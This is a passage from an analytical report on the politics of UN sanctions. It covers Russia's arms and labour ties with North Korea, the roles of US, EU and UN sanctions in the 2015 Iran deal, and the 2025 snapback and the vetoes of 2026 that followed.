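Workers may also bring home skills that North Korea can use to build its own weapons. Alabuga makes the Geran, a Russian version of an Iranian attack drone, and reportedly produces more than 5,500 drones a month, according to CSIS, an American think tank. Victor Cha of CSIS and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute expect technicians to return with experience of mass production (The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026)). Ukrainian intelligence names a blacklisted arms exporter as the recruiter,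 which suggests that Pyongyang wants the workers' skills as well as their wages.

On 7 September 2026 Russia and North Korea opened a road bridge over the Tumen River. Until then only a railway had connected them overland (Meduza, *Russia and North Korea open first road bridge between the two countries*, 2026). The bridge can carry up to 300 vehicles a day (The Straits Times, *North Korea and Russia open their first road bridge*, 2026). It will also make the trade harder to measure, because outsiders could photograph and count Russian ships at Rajin but cannot see inside a closed lorry.

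### Are the sanctions out of date?

Russia's government argues that the sanctions need to change. Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko calls them inhumane and open-ended, according to Vedomosti.

Russia has long objected to sanctions without an end date, yet it voted for ten resolutions that had none. It bargained for other things, such as an extra year to send North Korean workers home. That year ended in December 2019, and six years later Russia had at least 15,000 North Korean workers.

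The humanitarian argument has some force for fuel and ordinary trade. It is much weaker for labour, because the North Korean state takes most of the wages, and it is hard to see how it applies to a ban on buying ballistic missiles. The danger that prompted the sanctions also remains. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described "very serious" advances in North Korea's nuclear programme and put its arsenal at a few dozen warheads.

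North Korea's growing arsenal would not excuse Russia for breaking the sanctions while they remain in force. Russia could argue that the growth shows the sanctions have failed, which would be a reason to ask the Council to replace them.

### Why the gain outgrew the penalty

Russia's gain from defecting, G, changed more than any other term in the enforcement condition, H × r + P > G. Before the war, North Korea could offer Russia some cheap labour and a small amount of trade. When Russian guns ran short of ammunition, North Korea had shells in the right calibres and was willing to sell them.

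Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing the sanctions prevents harm worth 10 to Russia and that defecting brings a penalty of 10. If Russia would gain 15 by defecting, it enforces, because it would lose 20. If a shortage of shells raises the gain to 80, other governments can keep Russia enforcing only by raising the penalty above 70. By the time Russia needed shells, the United States and Europe had already imposed heavy sanctions on it over the invasion of Ukraine, which left them fewer penalties to add.

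The timing suggests that the lower penalty is not the whole explanation. Most Western sanctions came in 2022, but according to the MSMT, the arms deliveries began in September 2023, about 18 months after the invasion. That delay is consistent with Russia turning to North Korea when its own stocks ran down. The lower penalty may better explain Russia's diplomatic obstruction, since Russia joined China in vetoing new sanctions in May 2022, well before the deliveries began.

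If the war ended, Russia would gain less from breaking the sanctions, but it might still not enforce them. In August 2026 The Insider reported that Russia had tripled its output of explosives and still depended on North Korean ammunition. Even if Russia made enough shells itself, its factories would still be short of workers, and it would still have a new road across the border and a defence treaty with North Korea.

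## Did UN sanctions or US and EU sanctions bring Iran to the 2015 deal?

Sanctions on Iran, unlike those on North Korea in the same years, ended in an agreement. Iran reached an interim deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany in November 2013. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) followed in July 2015, and under it Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council deserves only part of the credit. China and Russia had voted for the UN sanctions, but the United States and the European Union had added their own sanctions on Iran's oil trade and banks, which the UN resolutions had barely restricted.

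### What the two sets covered

The UN measures were mostly restrictions on military and nuclear goods and freezes on the assets of people and organisations in the banned programmes, as the law firm Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025) sets out. None of them barred countries from buying Iranian oil.

| | UN, 2006–2010 | United States and EU, 2010–2012 |
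|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | No restriction | EU import ban; US penalties for foreign banks that paid for Iranian oil |
| Oil and gas industry | A non-binding remark about energy revenue | EU ban on selling key equipment and on new investment |
| Banks | Asset freezes on named organisations; a call for vigilance | EU freeze on the central bank's assets; EU and Iranian banks need permission to deal with each other; 14 Iranian banks expelled from SWIFT |
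| Insurance | A call to withhold it where it could help the nuclear programme | EU ban on insuring the Iranian state or shipments of Iranian oil |

(SWIFT is the Belgian-based network through which banks send each other payment instructions. It expelled the 14 banks in March 2012 at the EU's request.)

The UN sanctions alone did little to Iran's trade. Nephew managed Iran policy on the White House's national security staff and was later the lead sanctions expert on the American negotiating team. In *A Sanctions Approach to “Plan B” for the Iran Nuclear Problem* (2015), he notes that trade was still growing at the end of 2011, after four rounds of UN sanctions, almost entirely because of oil. The one dip, in 2008 and 2009, matched the fall in the oil price during the financial crisis. The economists Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy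 using Newspaper Coverage*, cite a study of 2006 to 2011 that found two-thirds of Iran's sanctioned non-oil exports went to other countries instead.

### How the United States reached foreign banks

The United States had banned nearly all its own trade with Iran in the mid-1990s, so it had little left to withhold. Secondary sanctions put pressure on foreigners instead, by making them choose between Iranian business and the American market. The most powerful of these targeted payments for oil. Congress passed it in December 2011, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2022) explains its rules, which worked roughly as follows:

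1. A refinery in, say, South Korea buys Iranian crude, and its bank sends the money to Iran's central bank.
2. The US president must then bar that bank from opening accounts in the United States, or strictly limit the ones it has.
3. A bank with a large dollar business would lose far more from this than it earns by handling oil payments. It refuses the payment, and the refinery has to buy its oil elsewhere.
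4. The bank is exempt if its country has "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. To keep the exemption, the country has to cut them again over each following 180 days.
5. From February 2013, even an exempt bank had to hold Iran's money in the buyer's own country. Iran could spend it on that country's goods or on humanitarian imports, but could not take it home.

The law set no minimum for a significant reduction. A group of senators suggested an 18% cut in the total paid. During 2012 the Obama administration granted exceptions to 20 countries, including China, according to the Congressional Research Service.

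| Buyer | Barrels a day, 2011 | Barrels a day, 2014–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600,000 | Negligible | About −100% |
| China | 550,000 | 410,000 | −25% |
| Japan | 325,000 | 190,000 | −42% |
| India | 320,000 | 190,000 | −41% |
| South Korea | 230,000 | 130,000 | −43% |
| Turkey | 200,000 | 120,000 | −40% |
| All buyers | 2.5 million | 1.06 million | −58% |

China's cut was the smallest of any large buyer's in percentage terms and accounted for only about a tenth of the total fall in Iran's exports, while the EU's accounted for about two-fifths. The Congressional Research Service, which published these figures, calls China instrumental in reducing Iran's exports, but that seems to overstate its role. If Washington had insisted on 18% less oil every 180 days, three rounds would have reduced China's purchases to about 300,000 barrels a day. Instead, the interim deal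 froze purchases at their existing level and ended the demand for further cuts.

China's more important contribution may have been to reduce its purchases of Iranian oil. Europe's embargo left Iran needing new buyers for 600,000 barrels a day, and China could have bought much of that at a discount if it had been determined to rescue Iran.

### How badly did the sanctions hurt?

| Measure | Change | Source |
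|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports | From 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by the end of 2013 | Congressional Research Service |
| Output | −5.8% in 2012–13, then −1.7% in 2013–14 | World Bank, quoted by Nephew |
| Inflation | 30% to 40% officially; about 60% by another estimate | Nephew; Congressional Research Service |
| Free-market value of the rial | Average fall of 17% a year from mid-2005 to mid-2013, compared with 8% a year over the previous eight years | Laudati and Pesaran |
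| Vehicle production | Down about 60% from 2011 to 2013 | Congressional Research Service |

The rial's average does not show its sudden drops. Laudati and Pesaran found that the currency typically fell sharply, and too far, when new sanctions took effect or when a government merely announced them. Higher inflation and lower output followed within three to six months. By the time the JCPOA was in force, a dollar cost about 35,000 rials on the open market.

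Estimates of the damage to output differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. The World Bank's two figures add up to a fall of a little over 7%. The Congressional Research Service gives a figure of roughly 20% between 2011 and 2015. That is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's figures if it means an actual decline, but it is close to one estimate of how far output fell short of what Iran would have produced without the sanctions. For that estimate, the economist Gharehgozli built a "synthetic" Iran from 13 other economies, weighted to resemble Iran before 2011, and found that by 2014 Iran's economy was as much as 17% smaller than the synthetic one.

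Gharehgozli's method attributes the whole gap to sanctions, including any part that bad economic policy caused. Laudati and Pesaran are more cautious. They built an index of how heavily newspapers covered sanctions and tested how well it explained Iran's economy from 1989 onwards. They estimate that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4% to 5% a year over those decades instead of 3%. But about 83% of the variation in growth remained unexplained, and inflation averaged between 14% and 22% under all four presidents, including the one who faced few sanctions and had the best relations with the West.

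Iran also could not use much of the money it did earn. About $115 billion was held in foreign accounts it could not access, although it owed some $60 billion of that to creditors. This lack of access reduced the effect of the late-2014 fall in oil prices, which might otherwise help explain why Iran signed in 2015. Nephew (2015) reasons in *Implications of New Oil Sanctions on Iran* that a government already unable to spend most of its oil income feels little immediate pressure when that income falls further.

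### Did resolution 1929 open the way?

Even if the United States and the EU did nearly all the economic damage, the UN resolutions may have helped them do it. Nephew writes that Washington used resolution 1737, the first round of UN sanctions, as "justification and impetus" for persuading other governments to go further. American officials argued that the extra measures were needed to achieve what the Council had already agreed.

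The EU likewise used resolution 1929, of June 2010, as a basis for its own wider sanctions. Seven weeks after the resolution was adopted, the Council of the European Union put it into effect through *Council Decision 2010/413/CFSP* (2010), which added "accompanying measures" on oil and gas equipment, insurance and banking. In *Council Decision 2012/35/CFSP* (2012), which contains the oil embargo, the Council justified a ban on selling Iran more oil and gas equipment by citing the non-binding remark about energy revenue that China and Russia had accepted in resolution 1929.

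The decision then adds the ban on oil imports without citing the UN. Its legal basis is the EU's own treaty, which lets member states impose sanctions without the Security Council's permission. The immediate cause was a new IAEA report on Iranian work related to nuclear weapons. So resolution 1929 gave the EU political cover, but the EU did not legally need it.

Political cover can still matter a good deal. When Congress threatened foreign investors in Iranian oil with penalties in 1996, with no UN sanctions in place, the EU forbade its companies to comply. Two years later Washington waived the penalties for the French company Total and two others. After 2010 the EU's sanctions became nearly as broad as America's. The resolution does not fully explain the change, because the evidence about Iran's programme had also grown much more worrying by then. But it made it easier for European governments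 to present their measures as support for the UN.

The case that UN resolutions reduced oil purchases is weaker for Asian buyers. India says it is guided by UN resolutions, and its central bank stopped using a regional clearing system for Iranian payments. But no UN resolution called for India to buy less oil, and it was still buying 320,000 barrels a day in 2011, the year after resolution 1929. India made its large cuts after US law put its banks at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has historically imposed only the sanctions that the Security Council requires, so its reduction in 2012 also looks like a response to US pressure.

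Europe's embargo probably influenced Asia more directly than the UN did. The EU banned insurance for shipments of Iranian oil to any destination, which affected tankers bound for Asia if they relied on European insurers. The embargo also reassured Asian refiners that European competitors would not buy the oil they gave up, a worry that Nephew thought still shaped East Asian policy in 2015.

### Why both sides moved

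The relief Iran accepted in the interim deal suggests that it most wanted to escape US and EU sanctions. The United States let Iran bring home $700 million a month from its restricted accounts, between a fifth and a quarter of its oil earnings at $100 a barrel. Washington and the EU also suspended their sanctions on petrochemicals, and buyers of Iranian oil no longer had to keep cutting their purchases. Relief from the US and the EU was also quicker to arrange, since it needed no vote in the Security Council, but Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme for more than two years while every UN sanction stayed in force, until January 2016.

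Several other things had changed by 2013, including Iran's president. Hassan Rouhani won election that June and brought in officials who wanted a deal. Nephew attributes his victory partly to sanctions, which at a minimum created the economic conditions for it. That is plausible but hard to prove, because Iranian voters had many other reasons to want change. Rouhani's election also cannot explain how the talks began, because American and Iranian officials had started meeting secretly in Oman in July 2012, the month the European oil embargo took full effect. They met there again in March 2013, when his hard-line predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was still in office. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had therefore already allowed contact.

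The United States had also changed its position. For years Western governments had wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether. In the Oman talks the Americans signalled that they could accept a limited enrichment programme, and the interim deal let Iran continue enriching up to 5%. *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table*, in *The National Interest*, argues that sanctions "may not be as effective as is often claimed" and points to Iran's rejection in August 2005 of European proposals that would have ended enrichment in Iran.

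Iran had meanwhile improved its bargaining position by building more centrifuges. Just before the JCPOA, estimates of the time it needed to produce enough material for one bomb had fallen to a few months. Each new centrifuge made it harder for Washington to hold out for no enrichment at all. Nephew describes a spiral in which sanctions badly damaged the economy while the nuclear programme advanced, until both sides concluded that further escalation would not help them. Four months before the final deal, he also doubted that any increase in pressure would make Iran capitulate. His doubt deserves some weight because he had helped to design the sanctions and had every reason to praise them.

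These explanations are complementary. Iran should accept a deal if the sanctions relief is worth more to it than what it gives up. Heavier sanctions make the relief worth more, and permission to enrich reduces what Iran gives up. Suppose Iran values relief at 20 under light sanctions and 60 under heavy ones, and values what it gives up at 100 if it must end enrichment and 40 if it must only limit it. Iran would then accept a deal only if sanctions were heavy and it could keep some enrichment.

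| Terms on offer | Lighter pressure (relief worth 20) | Heavy pressure (relief worth 60) |
|---|---|---|
| End enrichment, or make large concessions on other matters (cost 100) | 2005: Iran refuses | 2018–2020: Iran refuses |
| Limit enrichment (cost 40) | 2021–2022: talks, but no deal | 2013–2015: deal |

The numbers are invented, and four cases can't prove a theory. The theory fits least well in 2021 and 2022, when President Biden tried to revive the JCPOA. American sanctions were still in place and Iran's inflation was about 45%, but its oil exports had begun to recover. Iran may also have refused because it doubted that the next American president would keep the deal.

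### American pressure without the Security Council

That doubt went back to May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA. By November he had restored all the American sanctions that the deal had lifted, under a policy he called "maximum pressure". This time the sanctions went against the Security Council's formal position, since resolution 2231 had endorsed the deal. The EU revived its 1996 law to protect European companies, and Britain, France and Germany set up a channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. The channel completed its first transaction in March 2020, for about $540,000 of medical equipment, and did almost nothing after that.

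Companies complied with the US sanctions anyway. Total abandoned a gas investment of nearly $5 billion, and SWIFT again disconnected Iranian banks, although the EU had not asked it to. In 2018 the United States gave new exceptions to eight buyers, including China, India, Japan and South Korea, but it ended them all in May 2019. India, Japan and South Korea then stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's total petroleum exports fell from a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, according to *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* (2026), by the American energy research group EPRINC. That was a steeper fall than in 2012 and 2013, although the pandemic had also reduced the world's demand for oil. India says UN resolutions guide it, yet it had cut its purchases by about 40% while UN sanctions were in force and ended them completely only when those sanctions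 no longer applied.

However, the United States could not keep Iran's oil exports down, because China continued to buy them. According to EPRINC, China bought 30% to 50% of Iran's exports before 2018 and 75% to 95% from 2023 to 2025. Total exports recovered to more than 2 million barrels a day, and Iran's estimated oil revenue rose from $15 billion in 2020 to $41 billion in 2025.

Price is one reason Chinese refineries buy Iranian oil. It sells for about $2 to $4 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, which would save Chinese buyers $1 billion to $3 billion a year. That saving is trivial for China as a whole but valuable to a small refinery. Many of the buyers are independent refineries known as "teapots", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) suggests that such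 buyers may have decided that the benefits outweigh the risk of American penalties. A firm that does little business in dollars has little to lose by step 3 of the mechanism. China's large state companies are more exposed, and its national oil company withdrew from a major Iranian gas project, perhaps to avoid sanctions.

Washington was also asking more of China. In 2012 it wanted China to buy less Iranian oil, and China could comply while still buying three-quarters as much as before. From May 2019 it wanted China to stop buying it altogether. That made compliance less attractive to Beijing, and in December 2021 China was importing about 600,000 barrels a day, more than it had under the 2012 exceptions.

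Iran's economy suffered at least as much as it had before the JCPOA. It shrank by about 8% in the year to March 2020, and the price of a dollar rose from around 35,000 rials to 265,000 by September 2020. Iran still refused to negotiate a broader deal that would also cover its missiles and regional policy. In mid-2019 it began to exceed the JCPOA's nuclear limits.

The comparison shows that the United States can badly damage Iran's economy without UN support, and that economic damage alone does not produce a deal. It cannot show that UN support made the difference in 2015, because the terms also changed. In 2013 Washington offered relief in exchange for limits on enrichment, whereas in 2018 it withdrew relief that Iran was already entitled to and demanded more concessions. Iran might not have accepted those terms even from a united Security Council. The later years also do not show that China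 would have cut its purchases under a UN mandate, since no UN resolution has ever required it to.

Trump returned to office in 2025 and ordered a new campaign to reduce Iran's oil exports to zero (Congressional Research Service 2025). Negotiations that spring ended when Israel attacked Iran in June, and UN sanctions returned in September. Another round of talks ended with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum that June, in which Washington promised an eventual end to all sanctions, but it came after a war and collapsed within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026).

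Only military force sharply reduced China's purchases of Iranian oil. The United States reimposed a naval blockade on 13 July 2026, and by late August Iranian suppliers were offering Chinese buyers less oil at higher prices (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*). China's imports from Iran had nearly halved since the war began (Gnana, 2026, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*), though strikes on Iran's energy industry had also reduced what it could sell. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* (2026) expected Iran to survive the latest financial penalties unless Washington also imposed meaningful ones on China.

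## What happened when UN sanctions on Iran were restored over Russian and Chinese objections?

UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, although China and Russia opposed their return and could each have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) restored them through a procedure called snapback, which all five permanent members had accepted ten years earlier in resolution 2231. China and Russia deny that the sanctions came back, and they have used their seats on the Council to stop the UN from supervising the sanctions.

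### How snapback reverses the veto

When the JCPOA took effect in January 2016, the Council lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran. Western governments did not want to depend on Chinese and Russian votes to get them back if Iran broke the deal, so resolution 2231 laid down a different procedure:

1. A participant in the JCPOA notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
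2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must.
3. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other resolution.
4. If it fails, all the old sanctions return together, without a further vote.

The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France can each restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft resolution. China and Russia can also veto it, but that would restore the sanctions they oppose.

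In the veto model, a member compares each draft with q, the level of sanctions that applies if the draft fails. Suppose the old sanctions stood at 5 and the deal reduced them to 0. Before a notice, China can keep them at 0 by vetoing every new draft. After a notice, sanctions return to 5 if the vote fails, so China has to persuade the members who want them restored to accept a lower level.

The procedure is not fully automatic, because a notice works only if the Council's president and the UN's staff accept that the sender was entitled to give it. In August 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA, the United States tried to use the procedure, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. The E3 rejected the attempt at once. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, said it was "not in a position to take further action" because members disagreed, according to DW's *UN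 rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020). Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government applied them.

### The E3's notice and two votes

The E3 gave notice on 28 August 2025, before Resolution 2231 and its snapback provision were due to expire on 18 October. The timing also allowed the 30 days to run out while South Korea presided over the Council. Russia was to take over in October and might have refused to act on the notice, as Indonesia had with an earlier one.

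The E3 offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with IAEA inspectors again, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. Russia presented this as real progress. France wanted specific steps, including an account of where the uranium was.

On 19 September the Council voted on South Korea's draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell short of the nine votes it needed (CGTN, 2025). China and Russia were at a procedural disadvantage, but they would have lost even if no country had a veto.

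A week later they proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same vote. Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines, and Slovenia wanted precise conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. An extension with conditions might have attracted more votes, though any of the three Western permanent members could still have vetoed it.

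Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in Europe). This restored the requirement that Iran stop enriching uranium and the restrictions on arms, missile technology and assets.

### Are the sanctions legally in force?

| Question | E3 and United States | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give notice? | Any JCPOA participant that believes there has been a significant breach | Only a participant that has kept its own side of the deal |
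| What has to come first? | Nothing, under resolution 2231; the E3 also say they used the deal's dispute procedure in 2020 | The whole of the dispute procedure, which Russia says never properly began |
| What did the vote of 19 September do? | It brought back six resolutions | Nothing, because the notice was void |
| What ended on 18 October 2025? | Only the parts of resolution 2231 that had lifted the sanctions | All of resolution 2231, and the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme |

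Russia made its fullest case at the March 2026 Council meeting transcribed in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It argued that the E3 had lost the right to use snapback by failing to give Iran the promised economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. Lawyers call this the clean hands doctrine, under which a party that breaks an agreement cannot use the agreement's remedies against someone else.

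The complaint has a factual basis, since the United States abandoned the deal first and the E3's trade channel did almost nothing for Iran. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, well before the E3 kept their sanctions in 2023, and resolution 2231 does not require a state to have kept its own commitments before it triggers snapback. Such a requirement would also make snapback nearly useless, because both sides usually have grievances by the time anyone wants to use it.

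The argument about the dispute procedure is better, but the E3 have the stronger case on the wording of resolution 2231. The JCPOA, which the Council attached to the resolution, sets out steps for settling complaints before they reach the Council. The paragraph of the resolution that governs snapback requires only a notice from a participant, not completion of those steps.

The date of 18 October adds little to the Russian and Chinese argument. According to Security Council Report, the Council was to end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on that date only if nobody had activated snapback, so the argument still depends on whether the August notice was valid. No court has settled that question. The UN Secretariat treated the notice as valid, told member states that the resolutions were back in force, and put the sanctions list back online. Russia says these actions violated Article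 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments.

### A committee with no chair and no experts

The 1737 Committee, which is supposed to oversee the restored sanctions, has hardly functioned. On 23 December 2025, the Council discussed Iran for the first time since snapback, and its members disagreed over whether the subject was still on the agenda (Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025)). China and Russia objected to the agenda but did not ask for a vote.

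Russia asked for a vote in March 2026 and again on 9 June, and lost both times by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Each time, China and Russia also blocked the committee's quarterly report, which the Council's president had drafted because the committee had no chair.

The American ambassador argued in March that objecting to the report proved that the committee existed. That does not follow, since a government can reject a report because it thinks the body that issued it has no standing. At the June meeting, Russia said it would not let the Council adopt any restrictions in the committee's name and would resist attempts to revive its panel of experts, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

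Each side blames the other for the missing chair. The Council normally allocates all its committee chairs as one package. Western members want the package to include the 1737 Committee, and Russia accuses the Europeans of holding the entire Council hostage over it. Since the package needs general agreement, either side could end the deadlock by conceding the point about Iran, but neither has wanted to. By August the dispute had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). According to the United Nations, the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the June meeting that the stopgap arrangement could not work in the long term.

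The committee seems to have continued only its work on exemptions. France said in March that countries from several regions had sent the committee requests and notifications, and the United States said it had approved the requests. Sanctions committees usually approve a request if no member objects by a deadline, and China and Russia had little reason to object to loosening sanctions they oppose. The requests also show that some governments treat the restored sanctions as binding despite Russian and Chinese objections.

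### The referral and the veto of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favor, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. One country could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

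China and Russia voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, which made its first demands and imposed its first sanctions within the year. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran again, both countries joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association thought Council action was unlikely. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said American and Israeli strikes had made it impossible to give inspectors safe access to the bombed sites.

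The next day China and Russia opposed a new attempt to reactivate the committee (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The Panel of Experts was a more urgent matter because its mandate was due to expire on 26 September (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Snapback had restored both the panel and the requirement to renew its mandate every year. The United States proposed an extension to September 2027, but China and Russia vetoed it on 17 September. Eleven members voted in favor, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

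The monitoring panel that Russia and China ended had never had any members, because the Council could not agree on whom to appoint (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The veto therefore changed little in practice, but it mattered more for the legal dispute. If China and Russia had abstained, the Council would have adopted a new resolution that treated the restored sanctions as valid, making it much harder for them to maintain that the Iran file closed in October 2025.

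The United States said it was not surprised by the vetoes. It had expected to lose the vote, but the vote still had some use because it moved the obstruction from closed committee business into public. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it debated the Chinese and Russian vetoes on 1 October. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said the sanctions remained binding on every member state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the JCPOA and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

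Sun also said China had "no selfish interests" in the matter, as China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. That is hard to accept because China buys most of Iran's oil, but the UN sanctions do not ban that trade, so China did not need to disable the committee to protect it.

### Did Russia have arms deals to hide?

American officials offer another explanation for the veto. The deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on banned cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The United States accuses both China and Russia of breaking the sanctions, but its specific charges are about Russia's arms trade with Iran. In March 2026 it told the Council that Russia had started buying Iranian drones in 2022, acquired close-range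 ballistic missiles from Iran, and recently supplied Iran with attack helicopters.

Whether these transfers were illegal depends partly on when they happened. In 2022 resolution 2231 still restricted Iran's trade in missile technology, including some drones. Russia denied using Iranian drones in Ukraine, while Iran admitted sending a small number before the invasion. That restriction lapsed in October 2023. *It's Time to Hold Iran Accountable at the UN*, a VOA editorial presenting the US government's position, cites resolution 1747 for the missiles. But that resolution did not take effect again until September 2025, and neither the editorial nor the March speech gives dates for the deliveries. Missiles that arrived between October 2023 and September 2025 would have broken no UN sanction.

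If Russia did deliver the helicopters, they are the clearest case. VOA dates the delivery to January 2026, after snapback, and resolution 1929 explicitly bans selling attack helicopters to Iran, so Russia cannot rely on the loose definition that left room for the S-300. However, neither American statement gives evidence for the delivery, and both come from a country at war with Iran.

Russia generally replies that the sanctions on Iran do not exist. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated that snapback had been illegal when he vetoed the panel. By that reasoning, a helicopter sale in 2026 would be ordinary trade. Russia cannot make the same argument about North Korean shells, because it accepts that the sanctions on North Korea are still in force. In the enforcement condition, denying that the sanctions exist reduces P, the penalty for defecting, at least among governments that share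 Russia's view or do not want to take sides.

### Could other countries do the monitoring?

France said after the veto that it would study how to ensure enforcement. Gulf News mentioned a possible team including France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the MSMT, which replaced the UN's North Korea panel after Russia ended it with a veto in 2024. By 1 October the United States was also pushing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). No such body appears to have started work by early December 2026. It is too early to call this a failure, because the MSMT's founders took nearly seven months after the 2024 veto to set it up and another seven to publish a report.

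An outside team could collect evidence without Chinese or Russian consent, but it would find it harder than the MSMT to appear impartial because the United States has been fighting Iran since February 2026. Gulf members would make the team less Western but hardly neutral, since Iran has attacked several Gulf states. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are plausible candidates. In June they joined the United States, France, Britain and three other European countries in calling on all states to enforce the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

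### Where the veto went

Snapback removed the Russian and Chinese veto from one decision. The other steps kept their old rules.

| Step | Rule | Could China or Russia stop it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | They return unless the Council votes to continue the relief | No | Restored in September 2025 |
| Hold a meeting | Nine votes, no veto | No | Meetings held over their objections |
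| Choose a chair, appoint experts, approve reports | Consensus | Yes | Blocked |
| Renew the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Vetoed in September 2026 |
| Enforce the sanctions | Each government acts on its own territory | Yes, on theirs | Both deny any duty to enforce |

Designers of a similar agreement could reverse the default at more of these steps. The panel's mandate could last as long as the sanctions. The Secretary-General could appoint the experts unless nine members objected, and the committee could publish each report unless all its members agreed to suppress it. The World Trade Organization has used a rule like this last one since 1995. Its members adopt rulings on trade disputes unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.

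The WTO also shows what happens if the designers leave one step open to a veto. Its members still had to appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body had too few judges to hear cases. A government that loses an initial ruling can now leave the case unresolved by appealing to a body that cannot sit.

China and Russia might not have accepted a more complete version of snapback in 2015. The version they accepted could only restore resolutions they had already voted for, and it expired after ten years. Reversing the defaults on experts and reports would have given investigators a protected position from which to examine Chinese and Russian companies. It would not have changed the last row of the table, because Russia would still decide what leaves its airfields.

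## Did rivalry on other matters end the cooperation?

The permanent members were rivals even while they agreed on sanctions. Russia fought a war with Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014, and within a year and a half of each event it voted with the United States on North Korea or Iran. Disputes over other matters did not end the cooperation immediately, but they may have weakened it over time.

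### Six shocks

| Shock | North Korea afterwards | Iran afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's war with Georgia, August 2008 | New sanctions after the nuclear test of May 2009, 15–0 | A resolution without new sanctions in September 2008; Russia then blocks any more |
| NATO's air war in Libya, March to October 2011 | Joint statement condemning a rocket launch, April 2012 | No new UN sanctions |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, March 2014 | Sanctions committee blacklists a shipping company, July 2014 | Nuclear deal and resolution 2231, July 2015, 15–0 |
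| Decision to place THAAD missile defences in South Korea, July 2016 | Five rounds of sanctions by December 2017, all 15–0 | All parties stay in the deal |
| US–China trade war, from July 2018 | No new sanctions, and no nuclear or intercontinental test to prompt them | China stays in the deal, which the United States has left |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Panel of Experts renewed in March, 15–0; new sanctions vetoed in May | Russia briefly holds up talks on reviving the deal |

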